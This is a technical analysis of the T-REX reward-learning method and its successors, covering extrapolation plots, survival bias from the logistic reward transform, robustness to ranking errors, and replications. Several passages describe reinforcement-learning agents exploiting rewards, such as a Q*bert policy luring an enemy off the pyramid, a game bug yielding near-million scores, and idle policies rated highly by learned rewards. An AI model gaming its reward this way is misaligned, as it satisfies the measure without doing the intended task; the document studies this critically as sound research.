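To test extrapolation directly, Brown and colleagues collected trajectories of widely varying quality, including some far better than the best demonstration, and plotted each trajectory's learned return, $\sum_{s\in\tau}\hat r_\theta(s)$, against its true return. If the learned reward extrapolates well, the learned return keeps rising with the true return beyond the range of the demonstrations.

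The learned returns tracked the true returns in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and in the MuJoCo tasks HalfCheetah and Hopper. The match was weaker in Pong, Hero, Q\*bert and Ant. Brown and colleagues gave no correlation coefficients, so readers have to judge the match by eye. They also rescaled the learned returns to the range of the true ones, which hides the reward's overall level, a constant that the loss does not determine.

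The plots compare total rewards, and a longer trajectory has more frames to add up. If better players last longer, a reward of +1 per frame would also produce a rising line of points. Trajectory length can't explain the result in HalfCheetah, where every episode has the same length, but it could explain part of the match in Atari.

A good plot also doesn't guarantee that the reward is safe to optimise. For D-REX, the additional trajectories came from PPO policies trained on the true reward, and the T-REX ones probably did too. A policy trained on the learned reward may reach very different states, where the plots don't show whether that reward is accurate.

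### Q\*bert: a high score from a poor reward

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour while an enemy called Coily chases the player. The learned reward extrapolated poorly in this game, but T-REX beat the demonstrations by a wider margin here than in any other game. Brown and colleagues examined the policy and found that PPO had learned a repeatable way to score by luring Coily into jumping off the edge, which none of the demonstrations showed.

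Agents trained on the real score find the same kind of trick. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained Atari policies with an evolution strategy, which tries many random changes to a policy's weights and averages the ones that score best. One Q\*bert policy gathered some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until the enemy was right beside it and jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed. The policy lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points to win a life back, so it could keep repeating the cycle. Luring the enemy to its death therefore does not by itself show that a learned reward is faulty.

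Chrabaszcz and colleagues also found a bug in the game. A second policy finished the first level and then jumped between platforms seemingly at random. The game didn't advance, the platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million. This worked in only 8 of 30 test games. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), the previous record was about 24,000, and even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug. Brown and colleagues described only the Coily trick for T-REX.

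A reward that extrapolated poorly may have led to the trick because the trick prolongs the game. If the player regains the life it loses in each cycle, it can continue indefinitely, and any reward that is positive at every step will favour continuing. This would also explain why the policy trained on a constant reward did so well in Q\*bert. But nobody reported whether that policy lured Coily, or whether the T-REX policy lost a life each time it lured Coily.

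### What the attention maps highlighted

Brown and colleagues also searched the plotted trajectories for the states with the highest and lowest learned reward in each game. They made attention maps to show which parts of the screen most affect the reward. The method covers a 3-by-3-pixel patch with the background colour, records how much the predicted reward changes, then moves the patch by one pixel and repeats. An 84-by-84 image has 6,724 patch positions, and each state contains four images.

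In Breakout, the highest-reward state showed many bricks destroyed and the ball heading for another. The map mostly highlighted the remaining bricks, with some weight on the ball and paddle. The lowest-reward state showed an untouched wall, and the map highlighted its bottom rows.

In Space Invaders, the highest-reward state showed every alien destroyed and the player's protective barriers intact. No demonstration had cleared all the aliens, so this state was better than any in the training data. The map highlighted the barriers but not the player's ship. The lowest-reward state came from the start of a game, with all the aliens alive.

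For Q\*bert, the highest-reward state came from the second level. The maps highlighted various stairs of the pyramid, but Brown and colleagues could not interpret the pattern.

They concluded that the networks were learning relevant features. The maps are weak evidence for this. They record the size of each change in reward but not its direction, so the Breakout map doesn't show whether a brick raises or lowers the reward. They also cover only two extreme states per game. In Pong, the maps mainly highlighted the ball, which is a relevant feature, but the policy trained on the learned reward still lost on average.

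A reward that simply rises as the game goes on could also have picked out several of these states. The lowest-reward states in Breakout and Space Invaders look like the start of a game, and the highest in Q\*bert comes from a later level. The start-time rule used in training encourages such a reward. Separating progress from elapsed time would require comparing states from good and bad games at the same point in the game, which the maps don't do.

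### How the logistic function rewards survival

Brown and colleagues applied a logistic function $\sigma$, which has only positive outputs, to the Atari rewards. A longer episode therefore always gets a higher total reward than the same episode cut short, even if the network gives negative rewards to the extra frames before $\sigma$ is applied.

Near zero, the logistic function is almost a straight line, $\sigma(r)\approx\frac12+\frac r4$. If the network's rewards are small, the total over an episode of $T$ steps is therefore

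$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(s_t)\big)\approx\frac{T}{2}+\frac14\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat r_\theta(s_t).$$

The first term is a half-point bonus for each step the agent stays alive. The second is the reward the network learned from the ranking, multiplied by 0.25.

The bonus can easily be the larger of the two. Suppose the network gives a 99 per cent probability that one 50-frame snippet is better than another. Their returns then differ by about 5, or 0.1 per frame. If the worse snippet's frames each have a reward of 0, the logistic function turns that into 0.5, and the better snippet's frames get about 0.525. A policy that always played like the worse snippet would collect a higher total if it survived just over 5 per cent longer. If the worse snippet's frames had a different reward, the better player's advantage per frame would change, but it could never exceed about 10.5 per cent.

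The ranking still matters because the bonus cancels out when PPO compares two ways of playing that last equally long. The bonus makes a difference only when one ends the game sooner. PPO also discounts later rewards, so survival in the distant future adds little to the total.

### The policy that did nothing

Two papers on a successor method, Bayesian REX, provide more evidence about survival. T-REX learns one reward function, whereas Bayesian REX samples many that fit the ranking by varying only the last-layer weights of a trained network. In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown and Niekum (2019) used trained T-REX networks for the fixed layers and tested the sampled rewards on four policies, A to D, saved at successive stages of PPO training on the true score.

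Episode length was highly correlated with the score, so a reward that gave a small positive amount at every step might overrate a policy that survived without playing. A test of this used a Breakout policy that never released the ball and ran until the emulator stopped after 99,994 steps. It scored zero, but its predicted return, averaged over the sampled rewards, was 6,256.2. Policy D, which scored 43.8 points, had a predicted return of 21.5.

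Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, trained the fixed part of the network on additional tasks, such as predicting the next state. Doing nothing still had the highest predicted return in Beam Rider:

| Policy | Game score | Steps survived | Predicted return | Predicted return per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
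| A | 480.6 | 1,372.6 | 17.1 | 12.5 |
| B | 703.4 | 1,412.8 | 22.7 | 16.1 |
| C | 1,828.5 | 2,389.9 | 45.5 | 19.0 |
| D | 2,586.7 | 2,965.0 | 57.6 | 19.4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 99,994.0 | 102.5 | 1.0 |

Across policies A to D, the correlation with game score is 0.998 for predicted return and 0.997 for the number of steps survived. For these four policies, a constant reward at each step would have matched the score almost as well as the learned reward did, so the high correlation alone does not show that the learned reward extrapolates well.

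The last column shows that the learned reward in Beam Rider was more than a survival bonus. Policy D received about 19 times as much reward per step as doing nothing, and doing nothing had a higher total only because it lasted 34 times as long. Discounting would reverse the order. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of $c$ per step that continues forever has a discounted total of $100c$, so the total would be about 0.1 for doing nothing and about 1.9 for playing like policy D.

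In Seaquest, the reward barely distinguished playing from idling. The same calculation gives 24.6 per 1,000 steps for policy D, which scored 887.6 points, and 24.7 for doing nothing, which scored none. The original twelve demonstrations included no recording of idling, so the ranking gave little indication of how to rate it. The researchers corrected this by adding a 3,000-step recording of the idle policy to the ranking as a bad example, which lowered that policy's predicted return from 2,471.6 to −321.7.

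These figures don't transfer directly to T-REX. Bayesian REX fits its last layer to whole games, which differ in length, so a positive reward per step helps explain the ranking if the better games are longer. The 2020 version also required the worst demonstration to have a return of at least zero, which favours positive rewards. T-REX usually compares snippets of equal length, so adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change its loss. Bayesian REX also passed its rewards to PPO without first applying the logistic function.

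### Ordinary T-REX networks and the same idle policy

For comparison, the 2020 paper tested an ensemble of five ordinary T-REX networks. The ensemble predicted the lowest return for the idle policy in all five games tested, which seems to be evidence against the survival explanation.

But the Breakout results suggest that the ensemble was penalising length instead of idleness. It gave a return of −39,338.4 to the idle policy and −5,389.5 to a policy that averaged 388.9 points. Both work out at about −0.39 per step. Policy A, which averaged only 1.8 points, ranked above both because its games lasted just 203 steps. (The returns are measured relative to policy A's, which makes little difference over such long games.)

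The logistic function would rank the idle policy first again. It turns a reward of −0.39 into about 0.40, so the idle policy would collect roughly 40,000 over 99,994 steps. The good policy could collect at most 13,762, because it lasted 13,762 steps and each could earn at most 1. The T-REX policy nevertheless scored 221.3 in Breakout, so PPO did not learn to idle there. Discounting may have helped, and so may the random actions early in training, which would have released the ball.

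### Clips of equal length

Comparing clips of equal length removes the effect of survival. One of the 2020 paper's authors played Beam Rider in four ways, for 1,000 steps each, and the researchers calculated the average return under the Bayesian REX rewards:

| Style of play | Game score | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1,092 | 12.4 |
| Bad | 396 | 10.7 |
| Adversarial: moves and shoots but tries to miss | 176 | 8.4 |
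| Deliberately terrible: doesn't shoot and seeks out enemy fire | 0 | 6.6 |

The order is correct, whereas a constant reward would have given all four clips the same return. The adversarial clip is especially useful because it looks like active play but scores few points. In Enduro, again with clips of equal length, the learned rewards also ranked good driving above alternately passing and being passed, staying beside the last car, and ramming other cars. However, each style had only one clip per game.

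In Space Invaders, the length of the recordings distorted the ranking. A player who hid behind a barrier without shooting survived for 938 steps and scored nothing, but had a predicted return of 83.0. Another player, who shot only some columns of aliens, scored 315 points but survived for only 728 steps and had a predicted return of 56.2. When the researchers kept only the first 600 steps of each recording, the three highest-scoring players had the three highest predicted returns.

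The learned reward didn't always rank trajectories of equal length correctly. Brown and colleagues also compared the first 2,000 steps of two trained Beam Rider policies. The policy trained on the true score earned 2,135.2 points and had a predicted return of 36.7. The policy trained on a Bayesian REX reward earned 649.4 points but had a predicted return of 68.1. PPO training had apparently produced behaviour whose learned reward was too high. This is a harder test than the human clips because the second policy was trained to obtain a high learned reward.

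Over full games of Beam Rider, two policies trained on Bayesian REX rewards outscored policy D because they survived more than three times as long. They scored more slowly, at 0.48 to 0.60 points per step compared with 0.90 for policy D.

### The missing constant-reward test

Training PPO with a constant reward per step, under the same conditions as T-REX, would measure the effect of survival most directly, but neither the T-REX paper nor either Bayesian REX paper reports such a run. The only close substitute is the constant-reward run for D-REX, which Brown and colleagues did because they were concerned that positive rewards alone might explain their Atari scores. The constant reward beat T-REX only on Beam Rider, which is also the game where the later policies gained by surviving longer.

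Enduro is still the clearest evidence that survival isn't a complete explanation, although the D-REX paper appears to be wrong that doing nothing can prolong the race indefinitely. In the 2020 tests, an idle car's race ended after 3,322 steps, the same as the weakest driver's, while better drivers lasted longer. More likely, the constant reward failed in Enduro because it gives a beginner no guidance. Overtaking a few more cars doesn't lengthen the race until the driver has passed enough of them to qualify for another day. T-REX did well in Enduro, so its reward must have given PPO some guidance before that point.

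## How accurate do the rankings have to be?

The main experiments used error-free rankings based on the true reward. People will make mistakes when ranking demonstrations, so Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX with imperfect rankings. On one Hopper task, it tolerated errors in up to about 15 per cent of pairs. With rankings from strangers paid to rank the demonstrations, it beat the best demonstration in five of eight Atari games. These results don't establish a general limit on ranking errors, because the harm depends on which pairs are wrong and how much the task needs an accurate reward.

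### Swapping neighbours on Hopper

For the first test, Brown and colleagues put the nine stage 1 Hopper demonstrations in their correct order, then added noise by swapping randomly chosen neighbours. They measured the noise by the share of pairs in the wrong order and averaged nine runs at each noise level.

The nine demonstrations make 36 pairs, and the first swap puts one of them, or 2.8 per cent, in the wrong order. Brown and colleagues found T-REX "relatively robust to noise of up to around 15% pairwise errors", which is about five wrong pairs. Performance declined gradually as the noise increased.

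Five errors of this kind leave most of the ranking intact. Moving a demonstration $k$ places puts it in the wrong order with at least $k$ others, so five errors can't move any demonstration more than five places. Ranking the worst demonstration above the best would take at least eight wrong pairs, or 22 per cent, because each of the seven demonstrations in between would also be in the wrong order with at least one of the two.

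Flipping five of the 36 pairs at random would be harsher than flipping neighbours. Neighbours often have similar returns, so a label that puts them in the wrong order is only slightly misleading. The two demonstrations in a random pair are 3.3 places apart in the ranking on average, and there would be a 14 per cent chance of flipping the label for the best and worst demonstrations.

Mistakes between similar demonstrations are realistic, though, because those are the hardest to tell apart. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl et al., 2025) simulated human error in much the same way for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. It added noise to the rewards before comparing two clips, which mainly flips labels between clips with similar rewards. The Hopper test is therefore a fair model of a careful judge who struggles to rank similar demonstrations, but a poor model of one who is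 careless or has misunderstood the task.

Hopper may also be an easy task for this test, since GAIL beat the best demonstrations there without any ranking. If the learned reward accidentally included a survival bonus, the agent could still travel far even as the reward got worse. HalfCheetah would have been a stricter test because a survival bonus makes no difference there.

### Rankings from Mechanical Turk workers

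The second test used real human ranking mistakes. Brown and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to compare the twelve computer-played demonstrations for each Atari game. The workers read a short description of the game's goal, watched two videos side by side, and chose the better performance or "Not Sure".

Brown and colleagues collected six answers per pair and used the most common one as the training label. They dropped pairs where the vote was tied or "Not Sure" was the most common answer, which left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs. The numbers of wrong labels in the table are calculated from the reported accuracy and the number of labels kept. Each T-REX score is again the best of three training runs.

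| Game | Labels kept | Wrong labels | Ranking accuracy | Best demonstration | T-REX, human labels | T-REX, true ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 54 | 20 | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,457.2 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | 59 | 7 | 88.1% | 32 | 253.2 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 58 | 24 | 58.6% | 84 | 0.03 | 586.8 |
| Hero | 58 | 13 | 77.6% | 13,235 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Pong | 54 | 11 | 79.6% | −6 | −13.0 | −2.0 |
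| Q\*bert | 58 | 14 | 75.9% | 800 | 66,082 | 32,345.8 |
| Seaquest | 56 | 11 | 80.4% | 600 | 655.3 | 747.3 |
| Space Invaders | 59 | 9 | 84.7% | 600 | 1,005.3 | 1,032.5 |

The main text of the T-REX paper gives the accuracy range as 63 to 88 per cent, which omits Enduro at 58.6 per cent. Enduro is also the game where the human labels reduced performance the most.

With human labels, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five games, compared with seven with the true ranking. It no longer did so in Enduro and Pong, and it fell short in Hero with either ranking. Its Seaquest score was only 9 per cent above the best demonstration. The Q\*bert score was twice as high with human labels as with the true ranking, and the Beam Rider and Breakout scores were slightly higher. Wrong labels are unlikely to have improved the reward, so these gains probably reflect variation between training runs.

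Ranking accuracy alone doesn't predict the games in which T-REX succeeded. Beam Rider and Enduro each had 34 correct labels, and Enduro had only four more wrong ones. Yet T-REX scored two and a half times the best demonstration's score in Beam Rider and almost nothing in Enduro. Pong and Seaquest each had 11 wrong labels, but T-REX beat the best demonstration only in Seaquest.

Much of the difference comes from the games. In Beam Rider, a constant reward of +1 per step was enough to beat the best demonstration, so even a reward learned from useless labels might succeed. In Enduro, the reward has to be higher for better driving. The Enduro labels may have contained almost no information about which driving was better, since random guessing would get at least 34 of 58 pairs right about one time in eight.

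The reward learned for Pong was already poor with the true ranking, and wrong labels seem to have made it worse. The agent scored −13.0, which is better than the average demonstration's −15.6 but well below the −5.3 achieved with the constant reward.

The results on Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders are the best evidence that T-REX tolerates human error. Workers mislabelled 12, 20 and 15 per cent of the pairs, respectively, but T-REX still scored well above the constant reward in all three games, so its learned rewards must have contained useful information. These error rates are close to the level that T-REX tolerated on Hopper, although the workers' mistakes were not necessarily between neighbours in the ranking. Brown and colleagues did not report which pairs the workers got wrong or how far apart the scores in those pairs were.

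Brown and colleagues expected the workers' accuracy to be a worst case, because the workers had not produced the demonstrations and some may have clicked at random. Someone who knows the task well would probably do better. But these games have visible goals that are easy to describe, and judging performance on a task without a score could be harder.

### Why random errors cancel and consistent ones don't

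Suppose that each label has the same chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong, whatever the two demonstrations look like. If the better demonstration's predicted return is higher by $\Delta$, the average Bradley–Terry loss is

$$(1-\epsilon)\log(1+e^{-\Delta})+\epsilon\log(1+e^{\Delta}),$$

which is lowest at

$$\Delta=\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}.$$

The gap in predicted return that gives the lowest loss is 1.73 when 15 per cent of the labels are wrong, 0.41 at 40 per cent and zero at 50 per cent. Random errors shrink the gap, but they don't reverse the order unless more than half the labels are wrong.

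This calculation assumes unlimited labels. With only $n$ independent labels, the number of correct labels minus the number of wrong ones has mean $n(1-2\epsilon)$ and standard deviation $2\sqrt{n\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}$. For 36 labels with 15 per cent errors, the mean is 25.2 and the standard deviation is 4.3, so the correct labels are almost certain to outnumber the wrong ones. With 40 per cent errors, the mean is 7.2 and the standard deviation is 5.9, so the network could easily receive a misleading set by chance.

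Cutting demonstrations into snippets doesn't correct ranking errors. Each snippet pair takes its label from the demonstrations it was cut from, so five misranked demonstration pairs out of 36 lead to wrong labels on about 700 of the 5,000 snippet pairs. Sampling more snippets averages out the noise from cutting, but it repeats the ranking errors. Reducing the ranking errors requires more demonstrations or more opinions about each demonstration pair.

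Suppose that the judges of a shooting game always prefer the player who fires more often. If that player also scores higher in 85 per cent of pairs, the labels are 85 per cent accurate, just as they would be with 15 per cent random errors. But a reward for firing fits every label, while a reward for scoring fits only 85 per cent of them. The wrong reward therefore has the lower loss, and more labels from the same judges strengthen the bias towards it. PPO then trains a policy that fires as often as possible.

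Majority voting has the same weakness. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on automated judges, proves that averaging $m$ independent labels from randomly chosen people gives an unbiased estimate of what the whole population prefers. The variance of the estimate is $p(1-p)/m$, where $p$ is the share who prefer the second option. If each worker has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the better video, a majority of six, ignoring ties, is right 75 per cent of the time. But if some feature of the videos misleads 60 per cent of workers, the majority is wrong 75 per cent of the time, and adding workers raises that figure.

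Tests on language-model data showed the same contrast. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), researchers trained models to predict the ratings of simulated people. When 30 per cent of those people gave randomly noisy ratings, the predictions still explained more than half the variation in the ratings. The predictions were less accurate when the simulated people consistently rated up to two points too high or too low.

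### Ranking demonstrations by time

For the third test in the T-REX paper, Brown and colleagues ranked the same MuJoCo demonstrations by when PPO had produced them during training, from earliest to latest. This ranking needs no judge, but it assumes that later behaviour is better, which is usually true of a learner that is improving. The table shows distance travelled, with standard deviations in brackets.

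| Task and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, time order |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.52 | 46.90 (1.89) | 51.39 (4.52) |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 44.98 | 61.56 (10.96) | 54.90 (2.29) |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.87 | 143.40 (3.84) | 154.67 (57.43) |
| Hopper 1 | 3.70 | 15.13 (3.21) | 10.66 (3.76) |
| Hopper 2 | 5.40 | 10.10 (1.68) | 11.41 (0.56) |
| Hopper 3 | 7.95 | 15.80 (0.37) | 11.17 (0.60) |
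| Ant 1 | 1.56 | 4.93 (2.86) | 5.55 (5.86) |
| Ant 2 | 54.64 | 7.34 (2.50) | 1.28 (0.28) |

When demonstrations were ranked by time order, T-REX beat the best demonstration in the same seven tests as with the true ranking. Its average distance was higher than with the true ranking in four tests and lower in the other four. The clearest drop was on Hopper's stage 3, where the average distance was 29 per cent lower and results varied little under either ranking.

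Brown and colleagues wrote that the time-ordered policies outperformed BCO and GAIL everywhere except on Ant's stage 2. Their results show a second exception on Hopper's stage 3, where GAIL travelled 12.63 units and time-ordered T-REX travelled 11.17.

On HalfCheetah's stage 3, time order gave the higher average but 15 times the standard deviation. The figures cover only five PPO runs, so a single failed run could have caused the large spread. Four runs at about 183 units and one at about 40 would give almost exactly the reported mean and standard deviation. In that case, four policies would have come close to the 199 units that PPO reached with the true reward, and the fifth would have fallen well short of the best demonstration. Other combinations are possible, and Brown and colleagues did not publish results for individual runs.

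Ranking demonstrations by training time can introduce both random and consistent errors. PPO's performance goes up and down from one checkpoint to the next, and the ranking errors this causes should partly cancel. But anything else that changes steadily during training also correlates with the ranking. If a policy's movements become less random as it learns, for example, the network could reward smooth movement even when the body doesn't move forward. A policy that collapses late in training causes a worse problem, because its poor demonstrations are ranked near the top.

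The paper does not report how many pairs the time order got wrong, so these results can't be compared directly with the 15 per cent figure. The test also relied partly on the true reward, which Brown and colleagues had used to select the trajectories for each stage. Someone without access to it would have to select them another way, such as by taking the first part of a training run, and could end up with a different set.

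### Later measurements of label noise

Later experiments with similar methods do not support 15 per cent as a general limit, since some policies tolerated more errors and others failed with fewer. None repeats the T-REX test exactly, but all involve learning rewards from comparisons, and several use the same or similar simulated bodies.

In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) randomly flipped people's labels for pairs of clips from Hopper and from Walker2d, a two-legged walker. One of the methods they tested, Preference Transformer, learns its reward with a Bradley–Terry loss, as T-REX does. It then trains a policy from fixed recordings, without further interaction with the environment.

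Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested several methods on labels that a program generated from the true reward and then corrupted. One method, PEBBLE, keeps collecting comparisons while the policy trains and does not try to filter out mistakes. Their Quadruped is a four-legged body. The next table gives the average results for randomly flipped labels, and a dash marks a noise level with no reported result. Scores are comparable only within a row because the scales differ.

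| Method and task | No added errors | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Transformer, Hopper, medium-replay data | 74.5 | 86.3 | 49.8 | – | 58.7 |
| Preference Transformer, Hopper, medium-expert data | 89.6 | 78.5 | 68.1 | – | 53.1 |
| Preference Transformer, Walker2d, medium-replay data | 74.4 | 74.6 | 71.7 | – | 61.5 |
| Preference Transformer, Walker2d, medium-expert data | 109.7 | 109.9 | 109.4 | – | 93.7 |
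| PEBBLE, Walker | – | 864.2 | 563.3 | 534.8 | 127.0 |
| PEBBLE, HalfCheetah | – | 635.4 | 583.9 | 465.8 | 233.8 |
| PEBBLE, Quadruped | – | 267.6 | 175.5 | 130.1 | 98.0 |

The first Hopper row fits the T-REX result best, with no harm at 10 per cent and a large drop at 20 per cent. It confirms that result only weakly, because scores varied widely between training runs and the average was higher at 40 per cent than at 20. In the other Hopper row, the score falls steadily from the start. The Walker2d scores barely change up to 20 per cent.

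A policy's score can stay stable even as the learned reward gets worse. On the Walker2d medium-expert data, Rajaram and colleagues found that the correlation between the learned and true rewards fell from 0.50 with no added errors to 0.11 with 20 per cent, while the policy's score barely changed. Learning from good recordings may have protected the policy. A T-REX policy lacks this protection because it explores freely and never sees the demonstrations.

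Raising the error rate from 10 to 20 per cent cut PEBBLE's return by about a third on Walker and Quadruped but by only 8 per cent on HalfCheetah. Li and colleagues did not include an error-free run in these results, so we can't tell from them how much the first 10 per cent of errors reduced the return.

Ranking errors can do much more harm in robot-arm tasks. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated arm to press a button. A standard preference-based method succeeded in 16.0 per cent of attempts when 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, and in only 2.3 per cent when 15 per cent were wrong. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded every time. Adding a rough hand-written reward to the learned one raised success to 98.8 per cent at the lower error rate and 46.0 per cent at the higher one, so the harm from wrong labels also depends on what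 other information the policy receives.

The kind of error also matters in these experiments, but its effect varies by task. Li and colleagues expected mistakes between similar trajectories to do less harm, because such trajectories usually have similar rewards. They tested this with RIME, a method that tries to detect and correct wrong labels. On Walker, with 40 per cent of the labels wrong, the average return was 359.9 when the mistakes were mostly between similar trajectories and 119.7 when they were random. But on HalfCheetah and Quadruped, mistakes between similar trajectories did slightly more harm than random ones.

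Li and colleagues found a larger difference on CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright. Their judge, a small vision-language model called Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mislabelled 45.8 per cent of the pairs. The policy still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same proportion of errors was random (a return closer to zero is better). Most of the mislabelled pairs were images that looked alike, so the learned reward still captured the large differences.

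Errors that follow a pattern can reduce the return more than random errors do. Li and colleagues tested PEBBLE on HalfCheetah with errors concentrated on pairs where the learned reward was uncertain and the joint torques differed greatly. At a 40 per cent error rate, the return was 56.2, compared with 233.8 when the errors were random.

It is unclear how accurate human rankings would be for T-REX on robot tasks. Brown and colleagues collected human rankings only for Atari. In *TROFI*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) combined T-REX's reward learning with training from fixed recordings, but also ranked trajectories by true returns and left human rankings to future work.

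Human labels for other methods can be very inaccurate. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that people's choices contradicted the true reward in 60 per cent of pairs in one dataset for a simulated robot hand and 55 per cent in another. Random guessing would give about 50 per cent, so they may have been judging something other than what the true reward measures. In that case, more labels from them would not bring the learned reward closer to the true one.

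## What have replications and later comparisons found?

Nobody appears to have published a full independent replication of the eight-game Atari results. The later evidence is weaker and comes from one third-party version of the Atari method, smaller reimplementations on other tasks, and papers that ran T-REX or D-REX as a baseline for a rival method. Other papers reused the published T-REX scores or built its reward learning into new methods. T-REX often worked in these tests, most consistently on HalfCheetah, but its results varied greatly with details of the demonstrations and the code.

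### A third-party Atari version

The closest thing to a replication is T-REX-IRL, a public reimplementation described by AdrianAbeyta. It repeats the Atari procedure from training new PPO demonstrators to training a policy on the learned reward. The resulting scores were reportedly "much greater than any seen in the original demonstrations".

The code has three listed differences from the original. It draws new snippet pairs throughout training instead of preparing 6,000 in advance, fixes snippet length at 50 observations instead of varying it from 50 to 100, and uses 16 pairs per update instead of one. None of these changes alters the loss, so T-REX seems to work despite them.

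This version is only partly independent because it runs on the same PPO software as the original, with two files modified, and also takes the best average over three seeds. It supports the claim that other people can get T-REX to work on Atari, but it can't show whether the published scores were typical.

### Same demonstrations, different scores

The two Bayesian REX papers show how much changes in method and implementation can matter when the demonstrations stay the same. Both used T-REX's twelve demonstrations for each of five games and quoted the published T-REX scores without running T-REX again. Brown and Niekum worked on both T-REX and Bayesian REX, so this isn't independent evidence.

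The researchers trained one policy on the average of the rewards that Bayesian REX sampled and another on the most probable one. The table gives the lower and higher of the two scores for each version. In the 2020 paper, the network's fixed layers learned from the ranking, from extra tasks such as predicting the next state or the demonstrator's action, or from both.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | 2019, ranking only | 2020, ranking only | 2020, extra tasks only | 2020, both |
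|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 878.7–1,842.6 | 3,816.7–4,275.7 | 143.7–180.4 | 5,504.7–5,870.3 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 392.5–419.7 | 389.9–409.5 | 360.1–367.4 | 390.7–393.1 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 450.1–569.7 | 472.7–479.3 | 0–0 | 135.0–487.7 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 570.7–967.3 | 670.7–675.3 | 674.0–683.3 | 606.0–734.7 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 1,437.5–1,440.2 | 1,395.5–1,482.0 | 391.2–396.2 | 961.3–1,118.8 |

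Among the versions whose fixed layers learned from the ranking, Beam Rider scores range from 878.7, below the best demonstration, to 5,870.3. The extra tasks explain only part of this difference, because the 2020 version without them still scored at least twice as much as the 2019 version. In 2019, Brown and Niekum took their fixed layers from the original T-REX networks. For the 2020 paper, Brown and colleagues trained a larger network on 60,000 snippet pairs, scaled the sampled rewards differently and drew twice as many samples, but they didn't test these changes one at a time. Luck in PPO training may also have contributed, since each score is an average over 30 games and neither paper states how many training runs were done.

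Even the highest Beam Rider scores are not clear evidence of a better reward. In the D-REX experiments, PPO trained with a constant reward of +1 per step scored 5,583.5 in this game, between the two best Bayesian REX results.

Brown and colleagues concluded that combining the ranking with the extra tasks beat the ranking alone in three of five games. Comparing the higher score from each version also favours the combination in three games, by 37 per cent in Beam Rider, 9 per cent in Seaquest and less than 2 per cent in Enduro. In Space Invaders, the ranking alone scored about a third more. The extra tasks were a poor substitute for the ranking. When the fixed layers were trained only on the extra tasks, the resulting policies scored zero in Enduro and fell below the best demonstration in Beam Rider and Space Invaders, even though the last layer still learned from the ranking.

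The choice between the average reward and the most probable one also affected scores. With both kinds of training in 2020, the average reward led to a score of 487.7 in Enduro and the most probable reward to 135.0. (The table comparing kinds of training reverses these two scores, but a separate evaluation of the same policies supports the order given here.) In 2019, the most probable reward had led to the higher Enduro score, 569.7 against 450.1.

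In Breakout, every version of Bayesian REX scored at least 60 per cent more than T-REX. The gap may come from the logistic function that T-REX applied to the reward before passing it to PPO. Bayesian REX omitted this function because the raw rewards worked better. Better fixed layers are unlikely to explain the gap, because even the version trained only on extra tasks scored over 360. Nobody reported running T-REX without the logistic function, so its published Breakout score may understate how well its learned reward can work.

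### What three seeds can show

D-REX learns its reward with the same loss as T-REX, so a rerun of D-REX is indirect evidence about T-REX. Li, Pan and colleagues (2023) used D-REX as a baseline in *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*. They trained on six Atari games with three seeds each and reported the mean over seeds rather than the best seed.

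In the rerun, D-REX policies beat the best demonstration in three of the six games, whereas Brown and colleagues had originally reported success in every task except Pong. The gains on MuJoCo were also smaller. D-REX exceeded the best HalfCheetah demonstration by 53 per cent, compared with 418 per cent originally, and only matched the best Hopper demonstration, which it had originally exceeded by 77 per cent.

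These results don't contradict the original ones, because the demonstrations were different. But they do give a measure of how much scores vary between seeds, which Brown and colleagues didn't report for T-REX on Atari. If the scores follow a bell curve, three runs with mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$ give a 95 per cent confidence interval of

$$\bar x\pm 4.30\,\frac{s}{\sqrt 3}\approx \bar x\pm 2.48\,s.$$

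The multiplier is large because three runs give poor estimates of both the mean and the spread. Five runs would cut it to 1.24 and ten to 0.72. The last column of the table applies the formula to the published figures, assuming they are standard deviations across seeds.

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,092 | 4,675 | 1,678 | 506 to 8,844 |
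| Breakout | 230 | 234 | 157 | −156 to 624 |
| Pong | 20 | 1.3 | 14.0 | −33 to 36 |
| Q\*bert | 875 | 21,934 | 8,230 | 1,489 to 42,379 |
| Seaquest | 780 | 773 | 26 | 708 to 838 |
| Space Invaders | 880 | 806 | 189 | 337 to 1,275 |

Three runs provide so little information that some of the intervals include impossible scores. Only the Q\*bert interval excludes the best demonstration's score. In Beam Rider, the mean is four times the best demonstration's score, but chance still can't be ruled out at this confidence level.

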